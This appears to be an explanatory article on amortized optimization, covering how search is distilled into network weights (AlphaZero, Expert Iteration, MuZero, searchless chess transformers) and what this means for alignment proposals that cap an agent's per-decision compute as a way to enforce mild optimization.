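# Amortized optimization: compute spent on each decision and optimization stored in trained weights

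## What is amortized optimization, and why measure an agent's effort?

Mild optimization is a property that some AI safety researchers want artificial agents to have. A mildly optimizing agent asked to paint one car pink would paint it and stop, without spending years perfecting the paint or turning everything within reach into pink cars. The example comes from work on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Yudkowsky (2016) used a larger version in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, which lists research problems in building an advanced AI that can paint all cars pink without filling the universe with pink cars.

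An agent may put far more effort into a goal than it needs to, even if its score has a maximum. Suppose it scores 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 if none is. No plan is certain to succeed, so the agent still prefers a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success to one with a 0.999 chance, and it may prefer a plan with guards, cameras and a spare car to both. A rule that accepts any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of success would still allow the plan with guards. *Task (AI goal)*, an entry on the alignment reference website Arbital, therefore requires that the agent find no series of plans that fulfil its goal better and better by using more and more effort.

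Limiting the effort itself looks like a way to achieve this. An effort measure is a number meant to track how hard an agent is optimizing, computed from the resources it uses. An effort limit is a cap or penalty on that number. An agent under a tight limit presumably couldn't run the long search that ends in guards and spare cars.

The obvious way to measure an agent's effort is to count its computation, usually in floating-point operations (FLOPs). A FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. Per-decision compute is the arithmetic a system does while making one decision, but much of the arithmetic behind that decision may have happened long before. In amortized optimization, a system learns a mapping from situations to good actions in advance, so it may later act very well with very little per-decision compute.

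### Calculation and trained intuition

Two chess players can reach the same move in different ways. One calculates, working through captures and replies until she finds a good line. This is direct optimization, which means searching for a good action at the moment of decision, for that decision alone. The other moves her knight at once, because she has learned from thousands of earlier games where knights belong in such positions. She is relying on amortized optimization. Most human players do some of both.

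A chess program that calculates performs a tree search, exploring possible continuations before it moves. The current position is the root of the tree, every legal move starts a branch, and every reply splits the branch again. With thirty legal moves at each turn, looking two moves ahead for each side already gives 30⁴, or 810,000, positions.

The counterpart of intuition is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers, called weights, that training sets. One run of the network from input to output is called a forward pass. A policy network proposes actions by taking in a position and giving a probability for each legal move. A value network takes in a position and gives a single number that estimates how good the position is.

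Programs can use both networks inside a search. Monte Carlo tree search runs many short simulations. Each simulation follows moves down the tree that the policy network rates highly or that did well in earlier simulations. When it reaches a new position, it uses the value network's estimate instead of playing the game to the end, and passes that estimate back up to the root. After enough simulations, the program plays the move that did best.

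A program that doesn't use a search tree is a searchless agent. It may play the policy network's top move, which takes one forward pass, or it may run the value network on the position after each legal move and choose the move with the best result, which takes perhaps thirty. The second variant looks one move ahead, so the boundary between searchless agents and search is not perfectly sharp. The first variant picks a maximum, as a search does, but it picks from a short list that the forward pass has already produced, and it never generates continuations and tests them.

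Beren Millidge brought this distinction into AI safety in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay that came out of his work at the company Conjecture and was in circulation by early 2023. He defines a direct optimizer as one that computes its response to each new situation on the fly and can use as much computation as time allows. An amortized optimizer learns a function from a dataset of problems and successful solutions, then handles a new problem by generalizing from them. In his chess example, a tree-search program needs only the rules and a very large amount of compute to play arbitrarily well, while an amortized player would have to see millions of games. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, direct optimization roughly corresponds to methods that plan at every step, and amortized optimization to methods that train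 a policy or value function and then apply it. Millidge expected the two kinds of optimizer to differ in their safety properties.

### From statistics to alignment

Alignment researchers took the word "amortized" from statistics, where inference means working back from observations to their hidden causes. Exact answers are often infeasible to compute, and the usual approximations take many rounds of random sampling. In *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013) asked how people can still recognize words, objects and scenes within a few hundred milliseconds. They suggested that people and robots solve many similar inference problems and so can do part of the work in advance.

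Their method estimated from samples how each hidden variable depends on the observed ones, in effect learning to run a statistical model backwards. A sampling algorithm then used these estimates as proposals for new observations. In one experiment on a network of 120 variables, they trained the method on ten inference problems and tested it on a different one. With little training, the large learned proposals did worse than an ordinary sampler because the algorithm rejected most of them. With more training, they reached good answers sooner.

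Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, tested whether people also reuse earlier inferences. They pointed out that standard inference algorithms are memoryless, so answering the same question twice takes twice the work. They asked 146 online participants to judge which officers in an army would defect when an enemy tried to bribe them. When a simple question came before a more complex one that contained it, a participant's answer to the first helped predict the answer to the second, with a correlation of 0.28. The correlation disappeared when the order was reversed. In a further experiment, participants responded faster when the simple question came first. The correlation is modest, but reusing stored answers would produce this dependence on order.

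Ritchie, Horsfall and Goodman applied the strategy to programming languages for probabilistic models in *Deep Amortized Inference for Probabilistic Programs*. Researchers in robot control and reinforcement learning had long been training policies that did the same job under other names. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) brought this work into one framework, whose notation applies equally well to a walking robot and a statistical model.

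### The mathematics of a learned solver

Let x be a situation, which Amos calls the context, and let y be a candidate answer. A cost function f(y; x) gives the badness of y in that situation. The best answer is the one with the lowest cost:

y∗(x) = argmin over y of f(y; x)

In one of Amos's examples, x consists of 45 numbers that describe the joint angles and velocities of a simulated humanoid, and y consists of 17 torques to apply to the joints. The function f is the negative of an estimated value, so a low f means good movement. Chess fits the same formula if y is a legal move and f is the probability of losing after it. Amos considers only continuous values of y, because derivative-based training methods often fail when the choices are discrete.

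A direct optimizer takes one x and runs a solver on f until it has a good y. An amortized optimizer uses a network ŷ_θ(x), where θ stands for the weights, to predict the answer. Training draws situations from some distribution p(x) and adjusts θ to make a loss small, averaged over those situations. In the formulas below E stands for this average. Amos distinguishes two main losses, and the first of them is the regression loss:

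E‖ŷ_θ(x) − y∗(x)‖²

This is the average squared distance between the prediction and the best answer. Someone has to produce the best answers first, typically by running a slow solver on many situations. The loss therefore suits distillation, which means training a network to reproduce the outputs of a slower or larger system. It works less well if a situation has two best answers. For example, f(y; x) = (y² − 1)² has its minimum value of 0 at both y = 1 and y = −1. If half of the training examples give one answer and half give the other, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is y = 0, where f is 1.

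The objective loss needs no solved examples:

E f(ŷ_θ(x); x)

Objective-based training scores each prediction by its value of f, the function being minimized, and adjusts the weights to lower that value. If a problem has two equally good answers, the network can settle on either one. However, training usually needs the derivatives of f, and it can get stuck at an answer that is better than nearby answers but not the best overall.

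Amos also connects this loss to ordinary search. If the distribution contains only one situation and a bare variable replaces the network, so that ŷ_θ(x) = θ, then training is direct optimization. Gradient descent, which improves an answer by small downhill steps, takes the same steps on the objective loss as it would on f itself. With many situations and a real network, training still takes downhill steps on f, but each step changes weights that all the situations share. "Stored optimization" is therefore a fairly literal name for the part of an agent's performance that comes from computation done in training and kept in its weights.

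Not every learned solver stops consulting f after training. A fully amortized model does: it maps x straight to an answer. A semi-amortized model goes on using f at the moment of decision, typically in several rounds. A common version starts from a learned first guess ŷ⁰ and makes K corrections of the form

ŷᵗ = ŷᵗ⁻¹ − α∇f(ŷᵗ⁻¹; x)

where ∇f points in the direction of steepest increase in cost and α sets the size of the step. At K = 0 only the learned guess remains. As K grows, more of the work moves back to the moment of decision. A chess program that runs Monte Carlo tree search with trained networks occupies similar middle ground, and Millidge observed that methods which plan nearly always lean on amortized components in this way.

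### The amortization gap

A network's prediction is rarely the best answer for the particular case. The amortization gap is the resulting loss in quality:

f(ŷ_θ(x); x) − f(y∗(x); x)

The amortization gap is zero when the prediction is as good as the best answer and positive otherwise. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured it in models that learn to generate images from a short list of hidden variables. An inference network takes in an image and predicts a probability distribution over the hidden variables behind it. The permitted family of distributions may be too simple to match the true one, which produces an approximation gap. The network may also fail to pick the best member of the family for a given image, which produces the amortization gap. To separate the two gaps, they optimized the distribution from scratch for each image,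 without using the network's prediction, until it stopped improving.

With a simple family of distributions, the amortization gap accounted for 1.34 of a total shortfall of 2.77 nats on handwritten digits (a nat is a unit of log-probability). It accounted for 4.22 of 7.28 nats on pictures of clothing, and 37.47 of 52.22 on a reduced version of a set of small photographs. Its share rose from about half to over 70 per cent as the images became harder to model. The networks fell short even though they had trained on all of these images. A larger inference network reduced the gap to 1.11 nats on the digits and 3.09 on the clothing. The exact shares may not carry over to other systems, because the figure for photographs comes from only 100 images and these networks are small by present standards.

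In chess nobody can compute the gap for most positions, because nobody knows the best move with certainty. Researchers compare playing strength over many games, usually on the Elo scale. Elo is a relative rating, and only differences between ratings have a meaning. A player with a lead of d points has an expected score per game of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1 and a draw counts one half. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of about 0.76. A lead of 400 gives about 0.91, or odds of roughly ten to one. If a program loses 400 points when its owner switches off the tree search, that loss is a rough measure of what the search was adding to the trained networks.

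### The break-even point

Users get speed in exchange for the gap. Amos timed a trained inference network on a batch of 1,024 handwritten digits. It took 0.4 milliseconds, while a general-purpose optimizer needed about 8 seconds to reach solutions of the same quality. Amos gives the ratio as 25,000, though the rounded times give 20,000. For the humanoid, the trained policy was about 1,000 times faster than solving for the torques from scratch, and about 700 times faster when the problem required planning over three time steps. A specialized solver might have narrowed these ratios. The ratios also exclude training, which Amos concedes often takes more computation than solving the original problems.

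Whether training is worth its price depends on how many decisions follow. Let C_train be the training compute, meaning all the arithmetic spent on producing the weights, including any search that generated the training data. Let c_search be the cost of one decision by search and c_pass the cost of one forward pass. For N decisions, search costs N · c_search in total, and the amortized route costs C_train + N · c_pass. Setting the two equal and solving for N gives the break-even number:

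N∗ = C_train / (c_search − c_pass)

Suppose that training takes 10¹⁵ FLOP, one search takes 10⁹ and one forward pass takes 10⁶. Then N∗ is 10¹⁵ divided by 999 million, or about one million decisions.

| Decisions | Total cost by search (FLOP) | Total cost with the network, training included (FLOP) | Average cost per decision with the network (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 10¹² | about 10¹⁵ | about 10¹² |
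| 1 million | 10¹⁵ | about 10¹⁵ | about 10⁹ |
| 1 billion | 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁶ |

After a thousand decisions, the network has used a thousand times as much compute as search would have. After a billion, it has used 1/500 as much, and training still accounts for half of the network's total.

The formula assumes that the network's answers are as good as the search's, or at least good enough for the purpose. A large amortization gap undermines the comparison, as does a change in the kind of situation the agent meets, because the saving applies only where the learned mapping still works. If users can check answers easily, they can send the bad ones back to the slow solver, as Amos suggests. The break-even number then rises with the share of cases sent back.

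N∗ also has a lower bound when the training data come from search. If a solver produced M examples using c_search compute each, training compute is at least M · c_search, so N∗ must be larger than M. For example, a network trained on a million searches saves compute overall only after it has replaced more than a million other searches of the same size.

An effort limit of 10⁷ FLOP per decision would forbid the search in the example but allow the network, even when both choose the same action. Adding a share of the training compute to each decision would raise the network's figure, but that share depends on how many decisions the network makes. Training adds 10¹² FLOP to each decision if it is spread evenly over a thousand decisions, but only 10⁶ if it is spread over a billion, even though the network and its choices are the same in both cases.

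## How does training turn search into a policy that can act without it?

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), is the standard example of training that moves search into weights. It starts with random weights and the rules of the game. It then plays against itself, runs a Monte Carlo tree search before every move, and trains its network to predict the results of those searches. After enough games, the network can propose good moves in a single forward pass. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero as a more general version of AlphaGo Zero, which had learned Go in much the same way.

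### One turn of the AlphaZero loop

AlphaZero uses one network as both policy network and value network:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here s is the position, p gives the move probabilities, and v estimates the game's result (−1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win). The program stores three numbers for every move a from a position s in the search tree. The prior P(s, a) is the network's probability for the move, the visit count N(s, a) is the number of simulations through it, and Q(s, a) is the average value those simulations returned.

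A simulation begins with selection. Starting at the root, the program repeatedly takes the move with the highest score, where

score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √ΣN / (1 + N(s, a))

ΣN is the total number of visits to all moves from s, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well so far. The second favours moves to which the network gives a high probability, and it shrinks as the search visits a move more often.

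Selection ends at a position that isn't in the tree yet. The program adds this position (expansion) and runs the network on it once (evaluation), which gives priors for the next moves and a value v. If the game is over at this position, the program uses the actual result instead of v. The program then backs the value up along the path to the root, adding one to each visit count and updating each average. The value changes sign at every level, because a good position for one player is a bad one for the other.

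When the simulations are finished, the program turns the visit counts at the root into a probability for each move:

π_a = N(s, a)^(1/τ) / Σ N(s, b)^(1/τ)

The sum runs over all legal moves b. With the temperature τ at 1, the probabilities are proportional to the visits, and a lower τ concentrates them on the most visited move. The program draws its move from π and stores π with the position as the policy target. At the end of the game it gives every stored position a value target z, the final result as seen by the player whose turn it was. Training then lowers a combined loss:

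l = (z − v)² − Σ π_a log p_a + λ‖θ‖²

The first term penalizes wrong forecasts of the result, and the second, the policy term, penalizes move probabilities that differ from those of the search. The third, scaled by λ, keeps the weights small. Unlike squared error, the policy term handles two equally good moves. If the search divides its visits evenly between them, the network learns to give each a probability of one half.

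### A position with three moves

In this example, a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, with network priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The constant c is 1.5, and Q is 0 for a move without visits. ΣN is 0 before the first simulation, so a common variant of the rule uses 1 in its place. The scores are then 0.9, 0.45 and 0.15, and the program tries A. If the network's value for the resulting position is 0.05, A's score falls to 0.50, which is still the highest, so A gets the second simulation too. If that simulation returns the same value, A's score falls to 0.47 and B's rises to 0.64, so the third simulation goes to B.

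Perhaps A wins a pawn but allows a dangerous reply, which the search discovers after a few dozen simulations. After 800 simulations, the numbers at the root could look like this:

| Move | Prior P | Average value Q | Visits N | Second term of the score | Score | New policy target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.07 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.125 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.30 | 650 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.8125 |
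| C | 0.1 | 0.24 | 50 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.0625 |

The scores are almost equal at the end because the move with the highest score receives the next simulation, which lowers the second term of its score. A has the worst average value but twice as many visits as C because its prior was six times as large. The target therefore combines the values found by the search with the network's priors.

With the old priors, the policy term of the loss is 1.19 for this position. It would fall to its minimum, 0.60, if the network reproduced the target exactly. If the network's value estimate was 0.1 and the player went on to win, the value term adds (1 − 0.1)², or 0.81. A training step slightly lowers the probability the network gives to A and slightly raises the probability it gives to B. The step also changes the network's outputs for similar positions that no search has examined, because the same weights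 are used for every position.

The result z is a much noisier target than π. If a player chooses B but loses because of a blunder twenty moves later, the position still gets a value target of −1. v becomes a good estimate only because training averages over many games.

### Why the gains compound

Suppose the network has learned the new target and the same position comes up again. If the average values stay the same, the selection rule gives the three moves about 18, 757 and 24 visits. The second search runs about 80 fewer simulations on A, and most of the simulations it saves go into the replies to B.

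The larger gain comes deeper in the tree, because the network supplies priors and values at every position the search reaches, and earlier searches have improved those as well. A value that once took hundreds of simulations may now come from a single forward pass, so the next search can start from that estimate and look further. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues), the paper on AlphaGo Zero, calls the search a "policy improvement operator" because its probabilities usually pick much stronger moves than the network's own. Training brings the network closer to the improved policy, and the next search improves on that. Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo Zero* that each iteration made the system only slightly better, but that the quality of the self-play games rose with it.

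AlphaZero's match against Stockfish, then a world-champion chess program, shows how selective a search can be with trained priors and values. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 70 million, yet AlphaZero won 28 of the 100 games and lost none. The ratio of positions doesn't measure the difference in compute, because the programs ran on different hardware and one evaluation by AlphaZero's network takes far more computation than one by Stockfish.

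The compounding depends on searches that correct the network. In the example, the second search would raise the target for B from 0.81 to about 0.95 even though no average value had changed, so a network can grow more confident without any new evidence. AlphaZero adds random noise to the priors at the root, which makes the search try moves to which the network gives low probability. AlphaGo Zero also guarded against bad updates by requiring a new network to win 55 per cent of an evaluation match before it replaced the old one in generating games. AlphaZero dropped this test and updated one network continuously.

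*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes the resulting trade-off when compute is limited. Short searches mostly repeat the network's first preference, so they produce many positions with little to learn from. Very long searches give better targets but too few of them. Braun's training program also favours stored positions where the search changed the network's probabilities a lot, but it draws some at random so that unusual cases don't dominate.

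### How much search goes into the weights

The published runs contain a very large amount of search:

| Run | Simulations per move in self-play | Self-play games | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, first run | 1,600 | 4.9 million | 3 days |
| AlphaZero, chess | 800 | 44 million | 9 hours |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 800 | 24 million | 12 hours |
| AlphaZero, Go | 800 | 21 million | 34 hours |
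| Braun's chess program | 300, rising to 800 | 3.25 million | 2.5 days |

A second AlphaGo Zero run, with a larger network, took 40 days and 29 million games. AlphaZero's chess training included about 3.5 trillion simulations if the average game lasted 100 moves, counting both sides. Each simulation normally required a forward pass.

Most of the hardware used to train AlphaZero was used for search. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's first-generation AI chips (TPUs) to generate self-play games with search, and 64 second-generation chips to adjust the weights. The second-generation chips were faster, so the counts exaggerate the difference, but a figure for training compute that left out self-play would omit most of the compute.

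Training a strong player now takes far less compute. Braun used a single machine with eight graphics processors and an estimated 100 billion simulations. His program trained the network on 836.6 million examples and used each new position about four times, which gives roughly 209 million positions and about 480 simulations per position. The finished network has 6.32 million weights and plays reasonably well without search, though it is much stronger with it. The strength figures come from matches against a restricted version of Stockfish, so they aren't directly comparable with human ratings.

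### Expert Iteration and iterated amplification

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) independently developed the same scheme in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. They called it Expert Iteration and tested it on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. A slow "expert", the tree search, finds good moves in individual positions, and a fast "apprentice", the network, learns to imitate them and generalizes to other positions. The apprentice then guides the expert's next searches. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) classes both Expert Iteration and AlphaZero as approximate policy iteration, a family of methods that alternate between improving a policy and fitting a network to the improved version. Both improve the policy by looking many steps ahead, whereas older methods often looked only one step ahead.

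Anthony and colleagues measured both halves of the cycle in Hex. For the first half, they trained a network on moves from a plain Monte Carlo tree search that ran 10,000 simulations per move and used no network. The first 100,000 positions came mainly from games played by a weaker version of the search. Three more batches of 100,000 came from the network's own games, so that training covered the positions it would reach in play. These batches added 120 Elo points. The final network, playing without search, won 87 of 162 games against the search it had imitated, so the two were about equally strong.

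The form of the training target also affected playing strength. One network learned to predict only the move the search chose, and another learned the search's full distribution of visits across moves. They failed to predict the chosen move about equally often, in 47.0 and 47.7 per cent of positions respectively, but the second network was about 50 Elo points stronger. When two moves are nearly equal, the search visits them nearly equally often, so the second network is penalized little for confusing them. Its training can then focus on positions where a mistake does more harm.

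The second half of the cycle puts the trained policy network back into the search. With the same number of simulations, the guided search won 97 per cent of games against the plain search. The network made each simulation take about twice as long, but the extra time explains very little of the advantage, because doubling the plain search's simulations gave it a win rate of only 56 per cent against the original version.

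In each round, the new apprentice normally can't become much better than the expert it imitates, and it may fall short of the expert by some amortization gap. Guo and colleagues had earlier trained networks on tree searches in Atari video games, and according to Anthony and colleagues, those networks played much worse than the search even with 800,000 example moves. The result in Hex on a nine-by-nine board is encouraging evidence for imitation, but the gap doesn't always close as fully as it did there.

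Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed a related scheme called iterated distillation and amplification. A person answers a hard question by dividing it into smaller ones and giving these to copies of an AI assistant. This step is called amplification because the person and the copies together should give better answers than the assistant alone, though more slowly. Distillation then trains a new assistant to give the same answers directly. In the next round, the person works with copies of the new assistant. Christiano compared the scheme to AlphaGo Zero, with the group of copies in place of the tree search and the new assistant in place of the network.

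Christiano wanted to train assistants on tasks that people can't judge unaided, while keeping the assistants' behaviour close to what people would approve of. Board games are easier in one respect, because the rules settle who won. A network with badly mistaken estimates will lose games, and training will correct it. Many of the questions Christiano had in mind have no such check, so an error in one round may pass into the next.

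### Planning with a learned model

AlphaZero can search only because it is given the rules, which let it compute the position after any sequence of moves. Most problems don't come with such rules. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) lists dependence on accurate simulators among the main limits on the successes of reinforcement learning.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which learns a substitute for the rules. An encoder turns past observations into a list of numbers called a hidden state. A second function takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward. A third predicts a policy and a value from any hidden state, just as AlphaZero's network does from a position. The search runs as before, but through predicted hidden states. These states don't have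 to describe the screen or the board, because training optimizes them only for accurate predictions of reward, value and policy.

The policy target is again the distribution of visits. The value target can't wait for a final result in a game that pays rewards along the way, so MuZero adds up the next n rewards and then uses the search's own estimate:

z_t = r_(t+1) + γ r_(t+2) + … + γ^(n−1) r_(t+n) + γ^n v_(t+n)

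Here r is a reward, v is the value at the root of a later search, and γ is a discount factor that gives distant rewards less weight. Because v comes from a search, training on this target also stores search results in the weights. A variant, MuZero Reanalyze, runs new searches on old experience and trains on the new targets, which can increase the optimization stored in the network without another move in the real environment.

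*Deep Reinforcement Learning (2026)*, a textbook, lists "latent imagination" among several other uses of a learned model. The best-known example is Dreamer, an agent by Hafner, Lillicrap, Ba and Norouzi. It learns a model of hidden states from experience and then trains a policy on short imagined rollouts, which are sequences of actions and their predicted outcomes. A value network estimates the rewards beyond the end of each rollout. Because the model is differentiable, training can calculate how a small change in an action would have changed the imagined return, and adjust the policy to increase that return.

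Dreamer trains its policy with an objective loss, as described in the previous section, rather than by copying a solver's output. The policy part of AlphaZero's training, by contrast, resembles a regression loss. Dreamer imagines futures only during training, and it builds no search tree. When it acts, it updates its hidden state and runs the policy once.

### Does planning help more in training or in play?

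MuZero uses search to produce training targets, to choose the moves that generate training data, and to choose moves after training. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separated these uses in eight tasks: three Pac-Man-like or Atari games, three simulated control problems, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and Go on a nine-by-nine board. They scaled scores so that an untrained policy got 0 and full MuZero got 100 per cent, and ran each variant ten times per task.

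| Use of deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| None; targets come from looking one step ahead | 46.7% |
| Training targets only | 68.5% |
| Choosing moves during training only | 66.7% |
| Both uses during training | 90.3% |
| Both uses during training, and acting afterwards | 100% |

The agent in the fourth row trained with search, then acted from its policy network alone and scored about nine tenths as much as full MuZero. Search during training raised the score 43.6 points above the one-step baseline, and search after training added 9.7.

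Of the two uses of search in training, providing better targets mattered more in Sokoban, Go and Cheetah, a control task where the agent makes a simulated animal run. Providing better data mattered more in the other five tasks, presumably because an agent that plays well reaches situations that a weak one never sees, and a policy can't learn good actions for situations missing from its training.

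The results varied more between tasks than the medians show. Search after training helped little in most tasks, but Hamrick and colleagues found it crucial in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a two-part pendulum. The agents used between 10 and 150 simulations per move, far fewer than AlphaZero. None of the five variants searched only after training, so the comparison doesn't show how much search would help an agent that had learned without it. The experiment is fairly strong evidence that a trained policy can act nearly as well without search on familiar tasks when the searches are modest, but much weaker evidence that it can do so in hard board games.

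More search after training didn't reliably help. With 625 simulations per move, the median score in the tasks other than Go was 4.7 points below the baseline, perhaps because errors in the learned model add up over long imagined sequences. Even when the real simulator replaced the learned model, large searches gained only about 2 points. A planner that expanded every move in turn, without using the priors, did much worse than the policy network alone. Hamrick and colleagues attribute this to the value estimates, which are poor for moves the trained policy rarely makes. A search guided by the priors mostly avoids those moves.

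Searches during training could also be shallow. Trees only two steps deep produced reasonable policies even in Sokoban and Go, although deeper trees did better there. If each two-step search corrects the network slightly, the network can apparently learn much of what a deep search would find over a whole training run. This is consistent with AlphaZero, where improvements compound because each search starts from the results of earlier ones.

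### Search and reasoning in language models

A language model writes its answer in small pieces of text called tokens, and each token takes a forward pass. Written reasoning therefore adds to the compute spent on each decision. A model that writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before a 20-token answer uses roughly 100 times as many passes as one that writes only the answer.

Researchers can teach a model to write out its own search by training it on search traces, which are written records of a search's attempts, dead ends and backtracking. Lehnert and colleagues did this in 2024 with traces of A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, on mazes and Sokoban puzzles. They then had the model solve puzzles several times, kept the correct solutions with shorter traces, and trained it on those. Its traces became shorter than those of A*. At first the model still searches in text when it makes a decision,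 but each round of shortening moves some of that work into the weights.

A more drastic method removes the reasoning altogether. The developer lets a model reason at length, keeps only its final answers, and trains the same model or a smaller one to produce those answers immediately. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (Yu et al., 2024), this worked for several methods that use extra computation on a prompt, but poorly for step-by-step solutions to math word problems.

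Repeated sampling is perhaps the simplest search a language model can use. If one attempt is correct with probability p, then at least one of N independent attempts is correct with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt is correct with probability p = 0.1, at least one of N = 16 independent attempts is correct with probability 0.81. A developer who can reliably recognize the correct attempt could use the selected answers as training targets, much as AlphaZero uses its visit counts. *Compute Aligned Training* (Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) compares its method with BoNBoN, which trains a model so that a single sample approximates the best of N.

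Search can also shape training without giving the model a target to imitate. *OPTS-TTPO* (Lu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) builds on PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that samples complete attempts and makes the more successful actions more likely. The method returns to promising points within an attempt and samples new continuations from there. Three continuations of the same opening would normally count three times as much as the opening, so the method reduces their weights to correct for the branching. With as many training samples as PPO and no tree search at test time, the average accuracy of four language models rose by 0.72 to 2.32 percentage points. The gains are small, but because the sample budgets were equal, they more likely come from the search than from extra data.

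Training a model for use with search can make it worse without search. Ousherovitch and Tewari trained a language model on competition mathematics with a loss that rewards at least one success in 64 attempts. This loss gives little weight to problems that the model would almost certainly solve in 64 attempts, and more to hard ones. Compared with ordinary training, success within 64 attempts rose from 59.8 to 67.6 per cent, while accuracy on a single attempt fell from 15.8 to 13.5 per cent. The standard errors are about 1.5 points, so the fall may be partly chance. Some fall would be expected, though, because the loss gives up some reliability on easy problems in return for more varied attempts at hard ones.

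## How well does a trained network perform without search?

The most extensive test of searchless chess so far used ChessBench, a data set from Google DeepMind. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on Stockfish's evaluations and had them play without tree search. Their largest network solved 95.4 per cent of a set of puzzles, about as many as AlphaZero with search. In a tournament, however, it was about 400 Elo points weaker than the version of Stockfish that supplied its training data.

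### The ChessBench experiment

Ruoss and colleagues extracted the positions from 10 million chess games that people had played on the website Lichess. For every legal move in each position, Stockfish 16 searched for 50 milliseconds and estimated the chance of winning after that move, called its action value. This produced 15.3 billion action values for about 530 million positions. Running one search at a time, Stockfish would have needed about 24 years.

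The researchers trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, with 9, 136 and 270 million weights. Each takes in a position s and a legal move a, and predicts the action value. The network divides the range from 0 to 100 per cent into 128 equal bins and gives each bin a probability. The agent plays the move with the highest expected value:

â(s) = argmax over a of Σ z · p_θ(z | s, a)

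Here z is the chance of winning that each bin represents, and the sum runs over all bins. The agent evaluates every legal move, so each decision takes one forward pass per legal move. Ruoss and colleagues put the average number of legal moves at roughly 30, while other researchers use 20 as a conservative estimate.

A network that only predicts the move Stockfish would choose needs a single pass per decision, but it plays worse than networks that predict values. When Ruoss and colleagues trained small networks on 40 million examples each, the value predictors finished more than 250 Elo points above the move predictor. They suspect that much of the gap arises because the move predictor learns only from the best move in each position. Similarly, in the earlier Hex result, a network that learned the search's full distribution over moves beat one that learned only its chosen move. The chess value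 predictors also used many more passes per decision, so the comparison isn't entirely fair to the move predictor.

Memorization explains little of the networks' strength. Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data. About 14.7 per cent of the positions in a separate set of test games also appeared there, but most of these came from the opening. Almost every game soon reaches a position that the networks have never seen, so they have to generalize from similar ones.

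### What search still adds

Ruoss and colleagues had each pair of agents play 400 games. The agents included their own networks, Stockfish, AlphaZero, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's method.

| Agent | Tree search when playing? | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChessBench, 9M weights | No | 2025 | 88.9% |
| ChessBench, 136M weights | No | 2259 | 94.5% |
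| ChessBench, 270M weights | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy network | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value network | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value network | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish, 1.5 s per position | Yes | 2935 | 100.0% |

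The cleanest comparisons are between the same program with and without search, because the weights stay the same. AlphaZero loses 693 Elo points when it plays its policy network's top move instead of searching, and 478 when it uses its value network to rate every legal move and plays the best one. Leela loses 566 and 440 points respectively. Even a 440-point loss would give the version without search an expected score of about 7 per cent against the full program.

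The Stockfish version that labelled the data was rated 412 points higher than the 270M model, which gives the model an expected score of about 9 per cent against it. That version spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move, including hopeless ones, for a total of about 1.5 seconds per position. Stockfish was rated 224 points higher still when it could divide 1.5 seconds freely among the moves.

Better labels may not close much of the gap. Ruoss and colleagues trained models with 9 million parameters on labels from searches lasting 0.05 to 0.5 seconds per move. Puzzle accuracy stayed between 83.3 and 85.4 per cent and was lowest with the longest searches. Label quality doesn't seem to have been the main limit for these small models, though a larger network might make better use of labels from longer searches.

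Comparisons between different programs are less reliable. AlphaZero, Leela and Stockfish were given the history of the game, while the ChessBench models were given little more than the current position. The programs were also trained differently. For example, Leela's value network beat the 270M model by 119 points, but it came from a project that had spent years improving its network specifically for chess.

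In Go, search made a much larger difference. In the original AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the full program an Elo rating of 5,185 and its network without lookahead a rating of 3,055. The 2,130-point gap implies odds of about 200,000 to one. No direct match could measure odds like that, so the estimate depends on results against programs of intermediate strength. The raw network was still a strong player, only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, the earlier version that had beaten the European champion Fan Hui.

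### Why the same network rates 2895 and 2299

On Lichess, the 270M model reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. Against other programs on the site, it reached only 2299. They used the lower figure to set the scale of their tournament ratings, so the ratings in the table can't be read as human ratings.

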